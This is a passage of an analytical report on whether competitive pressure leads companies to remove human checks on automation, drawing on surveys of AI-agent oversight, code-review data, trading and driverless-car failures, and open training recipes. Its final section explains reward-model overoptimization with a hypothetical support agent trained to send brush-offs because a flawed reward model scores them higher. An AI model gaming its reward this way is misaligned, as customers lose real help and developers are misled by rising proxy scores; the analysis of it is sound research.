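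Even when few tool calls are irreversible, a large share of jobs can include one. If an agent made 100 tool calls per job and the irreversible ones were spread at random, 55% of jobs would contain at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending emails to customers, so the true share is likely to be lower.

### Three surveys that seem to disagree

Three business surveys from the second half of 2026 give different impressions of whether companies are removing human checks. JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?* reports a sharp fall in human review of high-risk actions. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat in which companies became more cautious. About half of the companies surveyed by the consulting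 firm KPMG ban autonomous decisions in some situations.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result | Who paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpCloud, July 2026 | 800 IT leaders in the US and UK, at companies with 200–2,500 employees | Companies that require human review before high-risk actions | 25%, down from 40% six months earlier | JumpCloud, which sells software for controlling agents' access |
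| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 readers and panel members who chose to take part | Companies with agents that let some changes go live on automated tests alone, or plan to within a year | 56%, down from 75% in July | VentureBeat |
| KPMG, September 2026 | US executives | Companies that have defined high-risk situations where AI may not decide alone | 49% | KPMG, which advises companies on AI |

JumpCloud reports the sharpest trend, but on the weakest evidence. In its figures, the share of companies that let agents take high-risk actions with no human oversight rose from 11% to 26% by July. The earlier figures seem to come from a much smaller survey, JumpCloud's *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026), which had 261 respondents. That report gives the same 11%, and its figures for prior approval also average about 40% when weighted by the size of each group of companies.

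A 15-point fall in samples of this size is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a change in the questions or the companies surveyed could produce it. JumpCloud calls the trend "directional" because the wording, answer options, sample and screening all changed. Every company in the July survey used Google Workspace as its main office software. The wording matters a great deal, since elsewhere in the smaller survey 52% of American and 64% of British organizations reported using human approvals.

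The largest group of organizations in JumpCloud's survey, 44%, reviews high-risk actions after they happen. JumpCloud announced in its press release, *New Study* (2026), that most organizations had "abandoned" human oversight, but this is true only if few people take part in those reviews.

Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, because everyone answered the same questions. In the smaller JumpCloud survey, 48% of companies that were still testing agents required approval before high-risk actions, compared with 29% of those using agents in business-critical work. This is the opposite of what we would expect if markets rewarded caution. But each group had at most about 80 companies, and the companies most willing to trust agents may have been the first to use them for important work.

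VentureBeat's figure fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, but it was 66% in June, according to Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap*. With samples this small, the difference between June and August could be due to chance, so July may have been the unusual month. The August figure combines the 32% of companies with agents that already let some changes go live without human review and the 24% that were building systems to allow it.

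The share of companies that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% in a month. Support for unreviewed changes also fell from 88% to 61% among people with the final say on purchases, so a different mix of jobs among respondents doesn't explain the new caution. But different volunteers answered each month, and readers who had just had trouble with an agent may have been more likely to answer a survey about reliability.

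KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) covered 204 leaders at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. It has no earlier figure for such bans to compare with the 49%, so it doesn't show whether they are becoming more common. The most common way of controlling agents' risks, chosen by 52%, was to have a person validate the agent's output but not oversee each action.

One company could fit the findings of all three surveys. Suppose the payment company forbids its agent to close accounts, lets it send refunds without approval, checks those refunds the next day, and has an engineer approve every change to the agent's software. KPMG would count the company as having a ban, JumpCloud as having dropped prior review (if its managers call refunds high-risk), and VentureBeat as keeping human approval.

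Larger surveys also suggest that many companies let agents act without prior approval in some areas and forbid it in others. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers in which most organizations limited what agents could do alone. These surveys are too weak to show whether companies are adding or removing such limits.

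### When reviewers can't keep up

Software companies' records show whether a person reviewed a change, so they avoid the problem of wording. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

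Reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer covered rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became thinner, with reviewers writing comments on 21% of pull requests by the end, down from 39%.

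People reviewed more pull requests by the end than at the start, but many more also went unreviewed. At the start, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests and left 11 unreviewed. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and people reviewed about 211 of them and left about 99 unreviewed.

Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with only an AI review and automatic approval. Human review had become the bottleneck that Amdahl's law predicts, because there was more code than the reviewers could read. That gave the company a reason to skip human review for some changes even if it still considered it useful.

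The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, so less review caused no sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses hidden defects, because engineers undo a change only after someone notices a problem.

A wider study finds a similar pattern among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as before coding agents existed. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the rates are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific developers caused it. Among "fleet operators", the group with the most evidence of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below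 30%. These developers were already getting less review than others before they had agents.

### How much companies gain

Output roughly doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied. Comparing developers who used AI with colleagues who didn't in the same month, the researchers estimate that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and they can't tell from the data how much of it AI caused.

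By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer each month on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month, a 46% increase in output is worth $6,900, far more than the software costs. This assumes that each pull request is worth as much as before. Because the managers' target was a proxy, the researchers checked whether developers were gaming it and found no sign that they were. Typical pull requests became larger, and the extra ones weren't mostly routine maintenance. The researchers still couldn't measure what the added code was worth to the business.

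Much of the gain disappears before it reaches customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which Narayanan and Kapoor cited for the 30% rise in releases, also finds that developers with the full set of AI tools saved 180% more changes to their code but worked on only 50% more projects. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

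Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human stages such as review and release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that more of one can do little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model, with one human stage and equal weight on both inputs, is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

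where A is the amount of code and H is the capacity of the human stage. Both start at 1.

| Code (A) | Human capacity (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

In the model, ten times as much code yields only 26% more output, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing beyond that. Once code is plentiful, doubling the capacity of the human stage doubles output. A company with a fast agent therefore gains much more from getting work past its reviewers sooner than from a faster agent. It can hire more reviewers, give them better tools, or skip them, which is the cheapest option. The model does not include any harm that the reviewers would have prevented.

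The saving in labor is less certain than the increase in output. Scientific American reports that in a study of more than 500 developers by the software company Multitudes, engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests but also made 19.6% more code submissions outside their usual hours, so some of the extra output may have come from longer days. At the company with the doubling target, extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase.

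Measuring time saved has also become harder. In early 2025 a METR trial found that experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI. METR (2026) thinks developers probably gain more speed from AI now, but it considers the data from its follow-up experiment unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they may be the ones who gain most from it.

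IT managers generally don't expect smaller teams either. In JumpCloud's July survey, 58% of IT leaders expected AI to increase their department's headcount over the next one or two years, while a third expected it to eliminate some roles. Companies may care as much about reducing delays as about saving on wages. In KPMG's September survey, 49% of organizations reported faster decisions, and 37% reported better financial results.

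### Customer service and Klarna

Labor savings are easier to see in customer service. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI system that suggested replies to support staff. Staff solved about 15% more problems per hour, and less experienced workers gained the most. Employees still decided what to send, so the company saved labor while keeping the human check.

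In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profits that year, or about $57,000 per full-time job.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but its AI assistant continued to answer most chats.

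Klarna's early figures did not show this. At launch, the company said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. A good average could have hidden bad results on difficult cases, or the scores may have missed something that managers noticed later. Klarna took more than a year to change course publicly, even though poor service was hurting its own customers.

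### Will the need for reliability hold autonomy back for good?

Companies often say they keep people involved because agents are unreliable. In a survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by the software company Workato and Amazon Web Services, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025). According to Briefly's *How to make AI agents reliable*, agents that succeed in real use often take fewer than ten steps before returning control to a person.

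Limiting agents to short jobs makes sense when errors accumulate. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, it completes a ten-step job without error 90% of the time and a 100-step job only 37% of the time. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the 100-step job also succeeds 90% of the time. A company can use this improvement to drop the human check on short jobs, or keep the check and give the agent jobs ten times as long. With longer jobs, a person still approves the result but has far more to read, and so may catch a smaller share of the errors.

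As agents improve at a task, firms should therefore have less reason to keep human checks on it, as happened when the payment company's agent began to make fewer ordinary mistakes. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) found that 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them.

Some limits could last longer, even if errors become extremely rare. A bank may keep approval for very large transfers because a single error would cost so much. Legal duties also remain when error rates fall. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 47% of leaders named a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements as a reason for overriding an AI's output, more than named any other reason.

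Firms can also relax human checks before agents become reliable. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review shrank because there was too much to read. The longest Claude Code runs grew longer between model releases, which suggests that people gave agents more freedom as they got used to them. According to Renascence, VentureBeat's July survey found that companies whose agents had failed customers after passing internal tests were moving to remove human oversight. By August, 61% of companies that test agents before release had seen at least one such failure in the previous year, and support for unreviewed changes had dropped. Plumb notes that the survey can't show what caused the drop.

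A company that waited for proof that its agent was reliable would have to check many of the agent's actions. To be 95% sure that fewer than one account change in 1,000 is harmful, the payment company would have to check about 3,000 changes and find no harmful ones. For one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 checks, which would cost $1.2 million. If its employee caught only 13.6% of harmful changes, as Anthropic's testers did, it would need more than two million checks. A company can learn within weeks that common mistakes have become rare, but it may need years to learn this about serious ones.

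## What happened when trading and driverless-car firms took people out of the loop

AI agents are too new to have a long record of rare, serious failures, but older kinds of automation have one. Software took over most stock trading from people in the 1990s and 2000s, and developers of driverless cars began removing the human driver in the 2010s. Companies in both industries competed hard, and some failed badly. Their history can help test whether competition weakens safeguards or failures force companies to keep them.

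### Why being microseconds faster pays

Trading firms post prices on an exchange at which they are willing to buy or sell, called quotes. When news arrives, a quote is out of date, or stale, until the firm cancels it. Suppose a firm is offering 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index at $100.00 each. The price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, which makes the shares worth $100.05:

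1. The firm sends the exchange a message to cancel its offer.
2. Five rivals, who saw the same jump, send orders to buy at $100.00.
3. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order comes first, the rival gains $50 and the firm loses $50.

If all six are equally fast, the firm saves itself only one time in six. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. It requires only a faster reaction to public news.

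Every firm then has to invest in speed. Suppose six firms each make $10 million a year from such races, $60 million in total, and a faster connection costs $8 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and keeps $52 million. The other five must buy it too or win nothing. Once all six have it, each wins a sixth of the races again but keeps only $2 million. Real firms have paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables and space next to the exchange's computers.

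In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the design of the exchanges for the race to trade faster. They found that opportunities to trade on price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a matching fund typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005. By 2011 competition had made firms faster and cut that to 7 milliseconds, but the profit from each one stayed about the same.

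Under one proposal, exchanges would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than its rivals would gain from its lead only if news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the period, which would happen one time in 10,000. Firms that wanted to trade on a quote that the news had made out of date would also bid against each other, so most of the gain would go to the seller.

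### How much the race costs

Ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late, so researchers could see only the winners of these races. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed ones. They found an average of 537 races a day for each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers gave the win to a message that arrived second.

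The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping costs investors about 0.005% of what they trade, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase. At that rate, it would cost investors around $5 billion a year across stock markets worldwide. Budish worked on both papers and favors the reform they recommend, but the later one uses complete records instead of a few known trades.

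Electronic trading has still made investing cheaper overall. The race reduces that benefit by an amount too small for any one investor to notice, so customers have little reason to punish the firms that take part, while a firm that stays out loses immediately. Six firms won 82% of the races.

### What speed did to the checks

When brokers took orders by telephone and wrote them on paper, each person who handled an order had a chance to spot a mistake. Once software replaced those people, automated checks had to catch the mistakes instead. But if firms win races by 5 to 10 microseconds, a check that takes 10 microseconds can make a firm lose. This is an extreme case of delay raising c, the cost of a review in the payment company's rule.

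Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 people and firms in the trading industry for *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). Most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time. Two thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, as had every exchange. One firm had a second incident because a programmer introduced a new bug while fixing the error that caused the first.

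Some brokers dropped the checks entirely. Only members can trade directly on an exchange, but a broker can let customers send orders under its name. With "naked" access, those orders skip all of the broker's checks. The SEC, the US securities regulator, cited an estimate in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) that naked access accounted for 38% of daily US stock trading. It also calculated that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second could place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

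Other brokers refused to offer naked access because of the danger, but the SEC warned that without a rule they could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it too. Exchanges faced a similar problem. Nasdaq had won approval for its own restrictions but hadn't said when they would start, and the law firm Cadwalader presumed that Nasdaq preferred to wait until rival exchanges adopted similar ones.

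The SEC's market access rule, most of which took effect in July 2011, ended naked access. Brokers must run automated checks before an order reaches the market, blocking orders that look wrong or would exceed preset financial limits. A person doesn't have to approve each order, but brokers must review the controls every year and the chief executive must certify them.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

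Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed stocks. In July 2012 it began installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old program broke large orders into small ones and kept sending them until it had filled the large order. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, without testing whether the program would still stop when the order was filled. The new software reused the signal that had switched the old program on.

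At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned the old program by name. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and no one acted on them. The old program processed 212 customer orders that Knight had received before the opening, and sent millions of orders to the market in response. Staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those too.

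In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. Three large retail brokers temporarily stopped sending it orders, investors rescued it with $400 million in return for most of the company, and in 2013 it merged with a rival, GETCO. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, small compared with what Knight had already lost, which was the first under the market access rule.

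Knight bore most of the loss itself, though some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. The case therefore doesn't fit well with the idea that companies neglect safety because others bear the harm. A second technician could have caught the mistake before the market opened, without slowing any orders. If that check had cost $200, it would have been worthwhile even if it prevented such a loss only once in two million times. Knight evidently didn't see the danger. It had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a system mistakenly traded on test data, and had responded by fixing that particular problem.

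Knight's reason for omitting a check on outgoing orders is less clear. A check might have slowed its trading somewhat, but the SEC's order doesn't give that as the reason.

### Did firms add the brakes themselves?

The SEC expected most brokers to meet the market access rule with few changes, because they already had most of the required controls. It estimated that the rule would cost the industry about $113 million a year, though several firms thought that figure was far too low. Knight's loss was about four times the SEC's annual estimate. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had one for some strategies in one trading group.

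Naked access accounted for a large share of trading until the SEC banned it, and firms at every level told the Chicago Fed that they were looking to regulators to set standards. We would expect this if firms wanted better checks but feared being slower than their rivals. A common rule removes that fear but doesn't guarantee compliance. The SEC's rule had been in force for more than a year when Knight's servers malfunctioned, and Knight's own reviewers had concluded that the firm complied.

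Competition also continued under the rule. Suppliers developed special chips that run the required checks with almost no delay, so firms gave up less speed by complying. Markets Media, a trade publication, quotes an industry figure who asked whether such controls can be effective if firms keep making them quicker and therefore simpler.

Regulators and exchanges introduced trading halts after crashes in 1987 and 2010. US exchanges stop all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Since 2013 they have also blocked trades in a single stock too far from its recent average price, and they pause trading in it for five minutes if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds. No trading firm could have created these safeguards alone, because the market would have kept running if one firm stopped trading in a panic. Because price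 moves trigger them, halts can limit the damage from a faulty algorithm but don't switch it off.

### Uber removes the second operator

Driverless cars put people outside the company at much greater risk. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that Uber had removed several protections beforehand (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

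Uber put two employees in each self-driving test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did, until it gave both jobs to one person in the autumn of 2017. Uber said that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. With the same staff, it could run up to twice as many cars at once. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people per car.

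The Volvo also came with emergency braking, which Uber turned off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars interfered with each other, and the brakes couldn't handle commands from both. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it recognized the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms, and relied on the operator to take over.

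The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop or slow the car. But people are bad at watching for rare failures, as Bainbridge had warned in 1983, and the NTSB notes that they get worse at it as the automation improves. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

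Removing several protections at once can increase the danger much more than removing one. Suppose two operators and the Volvo's automatic brakes would each fail to catch 10% of the software's dangerous mistakes. If their failures were independent, only one mistake in 1,000 would get past all three. With one operator alone, one in 10 would get through, so the risk is 100 times higher. In practice, two bored operators might get distracted at the same time, which would make the second less valuable.

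After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay active, removed the one-second delay, and installed a system that alerts operators who look away. The speed of these changes suggests that Uber could have afforded them before the crash. Uber resumed testing after nine months, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. In 2020 it handed the business to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in that company.

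The NTSB attributed the crash to the operator's distraction and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It didn't investigate whether rivals had put Uber under pressure. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

### Cruise loses its permits

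Cruise went further and removed the safety driver. In June 2022 it became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, more than a year before Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In August 2023 California let both companies charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

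Cruise's public account left out the dragging. The company said it had played the full video for California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but the department said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

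Cruise's fines came to only about $2 million. Losing its permits did much more damage, because the company could no longer sell rides in its main market. A company that puts an AI agent on its help desk usually needs no such permit, so a regulator can't shut the agent down as quickly.

Cruise's driverless cars still needed human labor. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the company employed about 1.5 operations workers per car, and that staff had to assist the cars remotely every few miles. Drivers would have cost less, so Cruise was accepting higher costs in the hope of expanding quickly and needing fewer people later.

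### Did caution pay for Waymo?

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Around 2013, Google let employees try a system that drove on highways under their supervision, and cameras recorded some of them napping. Google gave up on selling a system that relied on an attentive driver and worked towards one that needed no driver. Waymo started carrying members of the public around Phoenix in cars with safety drivers in 2017, and in October 2020 it opened a service without safety drivers to everyone there.

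Waymo has kept its lead despite this slower approach. By February 2026 it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In a study of 56.7 million miles without a safety driver, its researchers estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads, though the company has an interest in that result. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

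Caution alone was probably not enough. Alphabet could afford to lose money on Waymo for more than a decade. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had no scandal like Cruise's, but it shut down in 2022 because its owners no longer wanted to fund it. A cautious company needs patient investors, and competition for funding can put it out of business before a careless rival has an accident.

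Tesla moved faster than Waymo to offer rides without an employee in the car. In June 2025 it launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. Tesla took seven months to make this change, compared with about three and a half years for Waymo in Phoenix, although Tesla had already collected data from millions of cars whose owners supervised the software. If Tesla can expand this way without serious crashes, Waymo's long period of supervision will look less necessary. If Waymo responds by shortening its own testing, that would support the view that competition weakens safeguards.

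### Who paid, and how soon anyone noticed

The cases differ most in who suffered the harm and how long it stayed hidden:

| Case | Who bore the loss | When it became visible | What happened to market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speed race | Investors, through slightly worse prices | After years, once researchers obtained the exchange's messages | Slower firms lost most races |
| Knight Capital | Mostly Knight | Within minutes | Some customers left temporarily, and Knight merged with a rival |
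| Uber | The victim and her family, then the operator and Uber | The same night | Uber left the business within three years |
| Cruise | The injured woman, then General Motors | The crash at once, the dragging within weeks | Waymo kept operating and took the lead |

The race view explains the trading case best, because being slower cost a firm money every minute, while the harm was spread so thinly that hardly anyone could see it. The car companies' failures fit the caution view better, since the careless firms lost their businesses and a more cautious one now leads. But state officials ordered both Uber and Cruise off the road, so customers' reactions alone can't account for those failures.

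These cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often companies remove people without serious consequences. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, the penalties were large but came too late to change the decisions that led to them. Uber ran its test cars with one operator instead of two for about five months before the March 2018 crash. Every night without an accident made the second operator look less necessary, and until the crash, the extra test cars were the only result its managers could see.

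## Do developers loosen the limits on training against a proxy?

Outsiders can rarely see how tightly a developer limits a model during training, whereas they could see that Uber had put one operator in each test car instead of two. Customers can't find out by using the product either. The best public evidence comes from open training recipes, which companies and universities publish so that others can repeat them.

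### What the KL penalty does

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With a KL penalty, the developer maximizes

reward − β × drift

Drift is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of a frozen copy made before this training. It is zero if both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the model gives more probability to answers that the copy would rarely give. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes drift.

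*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, gives the exact solution to this problem. In the ideal model, each answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the payment company's agent starts by sending a brush-off to 10% of customers and a helpful reply to the other 90%. The reward model wrongly scores the brush-off one point higher, because customers who get it stop writing.

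| β | Share of customers who get a brush-off | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

With the same reward model and data, cutting β from 1 to 0.25 turns an agent that usually helps into one that usually doesn't. If the rarer reply had actually been better, the same cut would have improved the service. How low to set β therefore depends on how much the developer trusts the reward model.

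### How true reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a developer optimizes harder against a proxy. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized language models against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold one.

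One method they tested was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n drafts and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the drift, the gold score followed the curve

d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the quality of the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, true reward peaks at d = 2 and is back to zero at d = 4. The table also shows how many drafts each d requires, and assumes for simplicity that the proxy score rises in step with d:

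| Drafts per reply | d | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With these numbers, a company that drafts fifty replies and sends the best one gets 98% of the possible benefit. Going far past the peak would take so many drafts that the cost of computing limits the damage.

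Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, has no such built-in limit. Its curve is d(a − b log d), which declines more gently and reaches zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so if 1,000 steps were ideal, about 2,700 would cancel the whole gain.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that true reward depended on how far the model had drifted from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty made the model settle closer to that point, which had the same effect on true reward as stopping the training early. For the same amount of drift, a larger penalty also raised the proxy score, so the score became more misleading. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings, and they used no KL penalty in the rest of their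 experiments.

If that result holds more widely, a recipe without a KL penalty isn't necessarily less safe, because the developer can stop training sooner instead. But the two methods create different temptations, since a developer chooses β in advance, while stopping early means ending a run while the proxy score is still rising. When true reward peaks in the table, the proxy score is 2 and would reach 3 with more training, so only a developer who measures true reward separately would know when to stop.

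The experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation and treated another model's judgments as the truth. Later work suggests that the pattern extends beyond that setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a curve of the same form, measured against GPT-4's judgments, in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The curve remained after correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers.

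The 2022 experiments also showed that reward models trained on more data gave better results on the true objective and less overoptimization, but they yielded no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) looks for such a formula, with the eventual aim of predicting how much performance a developer can reach. With a reliable formula, a company could work out whether to spend its next dollar on collecting better judgments or on training harder against the ones it has.

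### Open recipes that dropped the penalty

Several recipes published in 2025 left out the KL penalty when training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model with a check of whether the final answer is correct, because models tend to exploit learned rewards.

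The French company Mistral gave a similar reason in *Magistral* (2025), saying that the model diverges substantially with or without the penalty. The developers also found the computing power needed to keep a frozen copy for measuring the drift "unjustified". For a model with 24 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the copy takes up 48 GB of memory, and it has to process every answer the model writes. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long answers, follows DAPO in removing the penalty.

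Other recipes kept the penalty for drift. *Logic-RL* (2025) scores models' answers with fixed rules and still penalizes drift, so developers can keep the penalty when answers are checkable. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey from May 2025, describes two more recipes that kept it, REINFORCE++ and the method behind the Chinese model Kimi. These three recipes came out in January and February 2025, and the three without a penalty appeared between March and July. This could be the start of a trend, but six recipes are too few to establish one, and they may not reflect how developers train models now.

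The argument that models drift anyway is weaker than it looks, because a model that moves far from its starting point despite a small penalty may need a larger one. The argument is reasonable for mathematics because DAPO uses a program to check answers, so large changes in the model's behavior are mostly changes toward getting answers right.

These recipes also keep another limit, called clipping, which stops rewarding the model for making a word more likely once its probability has risen by a set proportion in a single update. With a limit of 20%, a word with a 1% chance can rise to about 1.2% in one update. Clipping limits how fast the model changes but not how far, since 25 such updates could take the word from 1% to 95%. Gao and colleagues observed that their training method's built-in restraint on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they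 didn't know why.

DAPO and Magistral also loosened this limit, by letting unlikely words gain more probability at each training step. Mistral said it wanted the model to explore rare but potentially useful reasoning steps. This change was therefore meant to improve performance, whereas Mistral dropped the KL penalty mainly to save computing power.

### Better proxies or stronger rivals?

A developer may train harder because its proxy has improved or because a rival's model scores higher, and an outsider who sees only how hard it trains may be unable to tell which. Under the earlier rule for optimization strength, a company whose customers noticed only a quarter of the shortfall stopped at x = 20, where the agent's true value was −200. If a better proxy cut the shortfall to a quarter of its size, a company whose customers noticed all of it would also stop at x = 20, but the true value would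 be 100.

The published reasons favor the first explanation, though developers would be unlikely to announce that they had loosened a safeguard to catch up. DAPO's developers did compare themselves with a rival, reporting a score of 50 on a mathematics competition against 47 for a DeepSeek model built on the same base. But in their breakdown of the improvement, they credit other changes and give no separate figure for removing the KL penalty, so the breakdown can't show that the penalty had been holding their scores down.

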